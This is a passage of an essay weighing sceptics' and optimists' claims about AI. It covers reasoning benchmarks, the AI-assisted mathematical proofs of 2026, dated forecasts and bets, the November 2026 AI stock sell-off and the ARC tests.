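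The difficulty is the word "always", which covers every source of data that some small program could imitate, including sources designed to hide their pattern, as a cipher does. No method quickly opens every padlock with 100 switches, because there are about 10^30 settings, but a padlock set to its owner's birthday may still be easy to open. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected that van Rooij's team had not shown human behaviour to be one of the hard cases, and that particular learning methods have biases that may suit it. The proof also uses no facts about human cognition, so if it ruled out learning to behave like a person, it would also rule out learning to read handwritten digits, which neural networks have done since the 1990s.

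### Multiplication, kiwis and towers

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of problems right when multiplying two three-digit numbers, but almost none when multiplying two five-digit numbers. They also trained GPT-3 intensively on multiplying small numbers, and it did nearly perfectly on those but failed on larger ones. Often it got only the easy digits right, such as the last digit, which in 347 × 896 depends only on 7 × 6. Dziri's team concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training.

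That described those models well but was a poor guide to what training could achieve. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. They first trained it to write out the whole calculation, then removed the steps from the training examples a few at a time. With ordinary training, the same network could not get beyond four digits. So the network was capable of representing long multiplication, and whether it learned the method depended on the training.

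*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 school math problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, though the best lost very little accuracy. In another test, the team added remarks that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy on this test fell by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by over 65 for the worst-affected model.

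Mirzadeh's team took the results as a sign that the models copied patterns of reasoning instead of reasoning. The team did not test people, who might also assume that a number in a school problem is there for a purpose. But the weakness has persisted, though it has become milder. Jia and Liang had found the same weakness to irrelevant sentences in 2017, and Li and colleagues found a version of it in 2026, when models applied requirements that did not exist.

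Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved most seven-disk puzzles but no ten-disk ones, and giving it the procedure did not help. Models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size they could not solve.

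Alex Lawsen replied within days that the models had reached their output limits. At ten tokens a move, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, and Claude could write only 64,000. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. When he asked the models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one.

Lawsen was right about the impossible river-crossing puzzles. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave models only solvable ones, and the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But output limits do not explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, and the same team still saw models fail at around eight disks.

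In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, they called the model repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes. If each vote had a 1% chance of being wrong, always in the same way, and the winner needed a lead of four, a wrong move would win about once in 96 million decisions. The whole sequence would then succeed about 99% of the time, whereas without voting its chance of success would be almost zero. The experiment shows that correction can stop errors from compounding, but not that the model could have organised the correction itself, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the work.

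### Open problems

If networks cannot go beyond what Marcus called their training space, they should be unable to do research mathematics, since no text contains the answer to an open problem. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had bet that AI would not match the best human papers by 2030, still judged that models could solve problems at about the level of math contests. That assessment quickly went out of date, according to Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

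In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A plain square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős knew that better-chosen grids give more, but thought no arrangement could do substantially better. The model found an infinite family of arrangements whose advantage over these grids grows as a power of n. OpenAI said this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Thomas Bloom, one of several mathematicians who published remarks on the result, expected similar successes in many other areas.

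In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by the company's Fable model. The conjecture, from 1939, was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how much the map stretches a small area around each point. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse is (u, v) → (u − v², v). Anyone can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

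Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, thought people could learn little about AI from the result, because machines are good at checking huge numbers of polynomials. According to Romero, Terence Tao examined the example and judged it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found it. Even if Blumberg was right about this case, his objection doesn't apply to proofs of general statements, which soon followed.

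On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results by an early version of Astra. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that there are non-sofic groups, an unusual kind of infinite group. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens at about $2,000. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

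The announcement made the achievement look more impressive than it was. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without proper citation, although OpenAI had claimed that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, noted that the $2,000 figure excludes failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success.

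### Corrections since October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

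By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought some contained errors, possibly serious. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody can calculate a success rate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

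Even a Lean proof needs some human checking. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to confirm that this statement is the famous problem. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

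Another result was a proof that the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to check the statement of the result. They were satisfied with it on 10 November, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that this is only the first half of a prize problem, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that the second half is far off.

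The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof, in 17 million lines of Lean, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later, after running the code through several independently written checkers. Nobody has read the whole argument, whose machine-written draft exceeds 250,000 pages.

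Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. The conjecture implies that the permanent, a number computed from a square table, takes far more arithmetic to compute than the similar-looking determinant. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independent checkers, though no full review by mathematicians had been documented.

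Other results from that week are less settled. On 24 November OpenAI claimed that the number of multiplications needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). OpenAI's paper allows division, but its Lean proof of the lower limit covers only methods that never divide, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, then noticed that the paper also contained a possible breakthrough on the size of logic circuits, a problem open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced it, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes it as still unconfirmed in December.

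Scott Aaronson presumes that proofs directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are correct unless he learns otherwise, because both companies have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). This presumption is reasonable for results whose Lean statement matches the claim, but too generous for the rest, given the October withdrawals.

### How much people contributed

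For the Riemann Hypothesis, the human contribution was substantial. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude supplied and credits Claude with the crucial steps.

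In other cases people contributed much less. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network, a decades-old open problem. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. The three checked and simplified the argument. They had no commercial reason to exaggerate the model's contribution, so their account is better evidence of machine discovery than a company's announcement.

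The claim that language models can't discover anything new was wrong for mathematics, because nobody had found these proofs before. All this work builds on earlier human mathematics, as mathematicians' own work does. The physics proof, for instance, extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

### Success on checkable problems

In February 2026, before these results, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on individual tasks, even open problems in mathematics, is not general intelligence, which they defined as flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They also argued that similar answers can come from different processes. In one comparison, language models rated news sources much as people did, but stayed confident where people withheld judgement for lack of evidence.

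Marcus and other sceptics are right that proving theorems doesn't establish general intelligence. They add that mathematics suits these models unusually well, because developers can train them on problems whose answers a program can check. If that explains the models' success, they should do worse at the parts of mathematics that no program can check, such as explaining a proof, crediting earlier work and choosing good questions.

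So far they mostly have. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. In August, Brown said that Astra was not posing interesting new conjectures. But Hector Pasten found that the October papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better, and several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself. The evidence supports the claim that ability is uneven, but gives little reason to think it will stay uneven.

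### Whether proof checkers vindicate the hybrid view

Marcus also claims that current systems vindicate neurosymbolic AI. In July 2025 he pointed out that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better on some tests when they could run code. Lean is certainly symbolic, since its checker applies fixed logical rules literally. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this checker with AI models, which it calls "fuzzy and statistical".

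Results on olympiad mathematics problems test the claim, because later systems worked without the symbolic part. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, combined a language model with a rule-based program. The program solved 14 of 30 olympiad geometry problems alone, and 25 when the language model suggested extra points and lines to draw. That year the company's systems, which relied on formal proof languages, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six, writing their proofs in ordinary prose without a proof checker or any other symbolic component.

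Astra's August results support the same conclusion, since by OpenAI's account the model translated its arguments into Lean only after finding them. The checker gave people a reason to trust those proofs but was not the source of the ideas. The checker may have contributed more to the work on the Riemann Hypothesis. A model could make at most about one error in 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing 17 million lines correctly at the first attempt. Claude very probably relied on the checker to find its mistakes, and LeCun's formula leaves out this kind of correction.

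Marcus was right that people would need symbolic tools before they could trust such systems on long arguments, and the errors Sutherland expects are in manuscripts without Lean proofs. But Marcus had also argued in 2001 that networks need built-in variables to reason with general rules, and these cases count against that claim. The models are ordinary neural networks that learned to write formal proofs about infinitely many numbers, and they use the checker as an outside program, as a mathematician might.

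## Bets, dated forecasts and predictions of a third AI winter, 2018 to 2026

Many of the predictions described so far had no date or clear test for success, so people can still argue about who was right. In recent years more critics and optimists have specified both, as Simon did for chess in 1957, and some have bet money on the result.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which sets out the terms of a bet on ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

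After the deadline, a panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. None of the ten tasks has a verdict yet, and the evidence so far is uneven.

1. **Follow an unseen film, including its jokes and twists.** Some models accept hours of video, but the task also requires knowing when to laugh.
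2. **Answer questions about a new novel.** In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues gave models pairs of claims about recent novels, one true and one false. GPT-4o judged both claims correctly 56% of the time and human readers 97%. Models have improved since, and Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought that AI could "perhaps" pass this task already.
3. **Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts.** Models still invent facts, though less often when they can look things up.
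4. **Learn almost any new video game within hours.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025, but its first run took about 800 hours and a specially built harness. Newer models learn short puzzle games much faster.
5. **Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.** Courts have caught lawyers filing invented cases hundreds of times. That is mostly evidence about careless lawyers, because a system that looks up every citation in a legal database could avoid the problem.
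6. **Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.** In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. It could compile the Linux kernel but had known faults, and Carlini, an expert, had designed the tests that guided the work.
7. **Write Pulitzer-level books.** In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained writers preferred passages by a model fine-tuned on an author's work to passages by human imitators. The passages were only a few hundred words long.
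8. **Write Oscar-level screenplays.** The same study is encouraging about style, but it didn't test plot or structure.
9. **Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little human help.** The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the best candidates, if the judges count mathematics as science.
10. **Translate proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.** In 2025 the company Math, Inc. reported that its Gauss system had done this for a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks, with guidance from experts.

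Marcus and Brundage later made the last task easier. The system now has to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results in or close to existing formal libraries, and it must get all 20 right. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

At the odds Brundage accepted, he should expect to lose money unless his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. If each task independently had a 90% chance of success, his chance would be 93%, so the odds would suit somebody who gave even the Nobel-level discovery about a 90% chance. He needs eight of the ten tasks, so he loses if the book, the screenplay and the discovery all fail. An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025, gives Brundage a 17% chance, based on 54 forecasters. Models have become far more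 capable since then, but he probably still needs nearly all of the other seven tasks as well as at least one of those three.

Marcus made a second forecast two days later in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, writing with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged this correct. The forecast deserves credit because it had a number and a date, and because Musk was predicting something much more dramatic for the same month.

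### Litt's concession

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, who had helped correct the Chinchilla scaling law, that AI would not be able to write top-quality number theory papers on its own by 2030. The papers had to match the level of those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and Litt was to judge. Besiroglu's wording capped the cost of running the model at $100,000 per paper. Litt would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won, so the bet made sense for him if he put the chance of AI succeeding below 25%.

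Litt conceded in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced Astra's ten mathematical results. In Be Giant's interview *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said that AI had still not met the standard but that he expected it to very soon. The *Annals* had not accepted any AI-generated paper. His concession is therefore strictly a new forecast, but an unusually credible one because it cost him money.

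Litt explained that he had assumed a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work in what he called a "fairly small sliver" of mathematics. He had also expected them to need the skills that mathematicians use. They did lack some of those skills, but he found that they could compensate with abilities in which they surpass people, such as their knowledge of the literature.

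### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters have also underestimated AI when predicting exact test scores. In 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score for each of the next four years. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised at the time by how much progress they expected by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, close to the forecast for three years later.

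The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in a larger group. In 2022 it asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about AI performance on MATH and two other language benchmarks, and about an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A comparison with events in 2025 showed that the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold medal by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

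These four misses are good evidence that informed people expected slower progress on tests, but they are not independent. Anyone who didn't foresee how much mathematical reasoning would improve with larger models and reinforcement learning was likely to underestimate progress on both MATH and the Olympiad. A forecaster who was wrong about test scores could also have been right about how quickly AI would change ordinary work.

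Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer formerly at MIT, has kept the longest-running regular scorecard among cautious forecasters. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. Many are of the form "not before" a certain year. His cautious predictions about driverless cars and household robots have been mostly accurate.

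His predictions about deep learning were hard to judge even though they had dates and criteria. He wrote that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories that the era of deep learning was over. A few newspaper articles could make that prediction correct even if deep learning was thriving. He also expected a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later said large language models had fulfilled this prediction. The timing was good, but LLMs are deep networks, so they are not beyond deep learning.

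### Radiologists, superhuman AI and 90% of code

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is probably the optimists' best-known failure. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, but those ten years have also passed. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing. Networks match specialists on some narrow tasks, but radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures, so his advice about training did not follow from his forecast about images.

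Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Taylor rated a version of this forecast "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that AI would "for sure" be smarter than any human at anything by 2026. In August 2026 he forecast that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 (Raj, 2026, *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*).

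In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He did not say whose code, or how to measure it. Taylor called the forecast false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code is a poor way to measure how much of a programmer's work AI has done. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. It failed as a forecast about programming in general. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Even if AI had written 90% of all lines by September 2025, programmers might not have become much more productive.

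Taylor also collected less famous forecasts. She gave the verdicts in the first four rows below, and the last row compares OpenAI's forecast with the mathematical results of 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will still fail at an easy word puzzle like one it failed in 2023 (Taylor) | 2025 | Wrong; she had underestimated progress |
| An OpenAI reasoning model will probably solve a Millennium Prize problem (Aidan McLau) | 2025 | Failed |
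| AI will score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (a user of X) | End of 2025 | Failed; the best score was 37.2% |
| The AI agent Manus will replace half of white-collar jobs (a user of X) | Within six months, 2025 | Failed |
| AI will make "very small discoveries", and more significant ones from 2028 (OpenAI) | 2026 | Correct for 2026, but too cautious |

The Riemann Hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, so its proof made McLau's forecast wrong by less than a year. But Claude and a mathematician produced the proof, not an OpenAI model alone. OpenAI's forecast shows that even a company with strong reasons to promote AI can underestimate it.

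### Warnings of a third winter

Predictions of a third AI winter are mostly harder to score. In May 2018 the researcher Filip Piekniewski published the essay *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way*, citing slow progress on driverless cars and fading enthusiasm among researchers. He wrote that a winter, like a stock market crash, was almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to date. That may be true, but no boom, however long, could refute it. Investment in AI grew enormously after the essay appeared.

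In *will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*, Mowshowitz set up a more precise prediction market. It resolves to "yes" if most people think, by the end of 2026, that progress had slowed greatly by the end of 2025 compared with 2021 to 2023. The rules exclude economic effects, so a market crash would not count. In September 2024 traders put the chance of a "yes" at 23%. The market is not due to settle until the end of the year, but Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated in 2024 makes a "yes" look unlikely.

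Talk of a bubble spread in August 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, gave the immediate causes as disappointment with GPT-5, a remark by Altman about bubbles and an MIT survey reporting that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Chollet suggested, with a question mark, that the bubble would burst in 2026. In February 2026 Marcus, in *Turns out Generative AI was a scam*, warned that the technology might "lay waste to our economy" once banks and investors began to fail. He gave no date or threshold, so this warning cannot be scored.

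Marcus's earlier predictions about money were more specific but less accurate. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, but in 2024 it raised one at a valuation of over $150 billion, and he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He then suggested, with medium confidence, that valuations of major AI companies might start to fall in 2025, but they rose.

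### The sell-off of November 2026

The decline came a year later. On 13 November 2026, Marcus (2026) reported in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that in six months shares had fallen 29% at Nvidia, 35% at the software company Oracle, and 54% at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He thought the bubble was popping, mainly because AI companies use similar methods and so compete on price while their costs keep rising. He also blamed the models' unreliability, and conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

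The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% the following week, its worst since March 2020, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). By 1 December the S&P 500, a broader index, had lost all its gains for the year, according to Faridi's *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* (2026).

NHPR lists causes other than failures of the models. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates, which makes borrowing for data centres more expensive. The Democrats had won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher regulation and fewer data centres. According to NHPR, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also resigned over a suspected affair with an alleged Chinese spy, though the board reinstated him on 23 November.

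Revenue at Nvidia and Anthropic was still growing quickly. Nvidia announced data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year was mostly an accounting effect. About $72.4 billion of it arose because investors held notes convertible into shares, and those notes became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss was $693 million, about 4% of revenue.

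Anthropic's future bills are a better reason for concern. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports commitments of at least $265.6 billion for computing and infrastructure through June 2030, and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Spread evenly over four years, the commitments come to about $66 billion a year. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, Anthropic would bring in about $67 billion a year and have almost nothing left for salaries and other costs.

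Other companies face the same problem. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank found most of the largest American cloud companies were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that JP Morgan expects data centres to need over $1.4 trillion of funding in 2030, more than current markets can supply. OpenAI's revenue was also reportedly $20 billion below earlier projections. Marcus therefore had good reason to doubt that the boom could continue on borrowed money.

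But a fall in share prices is not an AI winter as long as funding continues. In the same week as the crash, Anthropic raised $91 billion by selling shares to the public, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia had committed to $390 billion of future supplies, up from $279 billion three months before. Those commitments could become a burden if customers cancel orders, and spending often falls later than share prices. If large cuts to research and data-centre budgets follow in 2027, the predictions of a winter will look much more accurate.

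Even then, the technology would not necessarily have failed. Croucher compares AI to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when many of the companies that built networks went bankrupt but demand eventually grew enough to use the networks. A technical limit could cause a financial crash if customers stopped paying for models that no longer improved. The revenue figures so far don't show customers doing this.

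### The bet on a crash

A bet on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how much depends on the definition. In 2025 Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed on terms for a crash by the end of 2026. This Marcus is a market trader, not Gary Marcus. The trader pays $25,000 if there is a crash and receives $5,000 if there isn't. A crash means that at least two of these things happen:

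- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

The bet was worthwhile for Remmelt only if his chance of winning was above one in six. He first put it at about one in four but soon lowered his estimate to one in eight, while the trader put it at about 4%. Anthropic's 2025 figure was more than 11 times its threshold, and Nvidia's latest quarterly figure was nearly 13 times its threshold. Remmelt has almost certainly lost, even though AI shares fell heavily before the deadline.

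When he made the bet, he thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment while customers mostly kept paying, which is close to what happened in November. The two had considered measuring investment instead, but the trader wanted to exclude falls caused by interest rates, tariffs or the wider market. One measure they discussed, an Anthropic valuation below $30 billion, would not have helped Remmelt either, because investors still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in October 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026).

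### Why a simple tally misleads

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the hits and misses among prominent forecasts. By September 2026 it had settled five, and the only hit was a forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, one each by Musk and Amodei, and Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, though Altman had written only that they "may" do so.

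But the ledger is a deliberate selection of the loudest predictions. Taylor also found that most of the forecasts about 2025 that she graded had overestimated AI, and pointed out that people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make notable predictions. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers expect a breakthrough next year, and only those 20 publish forecasts. If the breakthrough doesn't come, every published forecast is wrong, although most of the researchers were right. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, complains that people who predict enormous change vastly outnumber sceptics in the media. If he is right, a tally of published forecasts will contain many more optimistic forecasts than sceptical ones.

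The forecasts for MATH and the Olympiad avoid this problem because the organisers chose the questions and every forecaster had to answer them. Those forecasters erred in the opposite direction, expecting too little progress. The two results are compatible because people who volunteer bold forecasts are not typical of those who answer surveys.

Counting correct forecasts also gives easy and hard ones equal weight. Three of Marcus's 25 predictions for 2025 were that generative AI would still be unreliable, hallucinate and make reasoning errors. All three came true, but they overlap, and few experts would have bet against any of them. His forecast of a four-task limit was riskier, so it is a better test of his judgement.

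Deadlines also distort the count. A claim that AI will do something by 2030 can be proved right at any time before then, but can't be proved wrong until 2030. Litt's bet ended early because he was losing. If progress had been slow, the bet would still be open, with his $250 uncollected and his forecast not yet counted. Very short deadlines, such as Amodei's six months, have the opposite effect, because the boldest optimists fail quickly and publicly while those who set later deadlines remain unscored.

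## Tests that could separate the positions

A test can separate two positions only if their supporters would assign different probabilities to its outcome beforehand. The bet between Marcus and Brundage meets this condition because both men accepted odds on named tasks. Hardly anyone disagreed with Marcus's forecast that generative AI would still make reasoning errors in 2025, so that forecast can't separate the positions.

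The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one position over another. It is the probability one side assigned to the outcome divided by the probability the other side assigned to it. As an invented example, suppose a supporter of deep learning gives a 50% chance, and a critic a 5% chance, that some model will pass a new test within a year. If a model passes, the ratio is 50/5, or 10, in the supporter's favour, and a reader who started at even odds should put about 91% on the supporter's position. If no model passes, the ratio is 95/50, or 1.9, in the critic's favour, and the same reader should put about 66% on the critic's position. If the critic explains after a pass that it was to be expected, this in effect changes the 5% to 50%, and the ratio falls to 1.

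Marcus and other critics expect neural networks to stay poor at tasks unlike their training data unless people add symbolic components. Supporters expect more training, longer chains of thought and better memory to be enough.

### The ARC tests

Chollet, who had argued in 2017 that networks generalise only locally, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill itself is a poor measure, because a developer can train a system to be skilled at a single task, such as Go, by giving it enough practice. He published a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

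In the first two versions of ARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill a hollow rectangle with the colour of the one dot in the grid. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a task in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2, where tasks combine several rules.

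ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but has to discover what these actions do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers had programs press keys at random for up to a million moves to make sure nobody could win the levels after the first by luck.

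The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level a model earns

(human actions / model actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person earns 25%. ARC Prize, as the foundation is usually called, planned to stop models at five times the human number, which would earn 4%. A total below 1% therefore means that a model failed to finish most levels, and not just that it was slow.

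| Version | Released | Early result | Best official score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20%, 2020 competition | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24%, 2025 competition | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50%, best model at launch | 100% |

The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the 100% depends on the software around the model.

For several years, the best programs for ARC-AGI-1 searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Models that answer without a chain of thought were still doing poorly on the same puzzles in March 2026. Critics who doubted only that pre-training would be enough can cite those models' poor performance.

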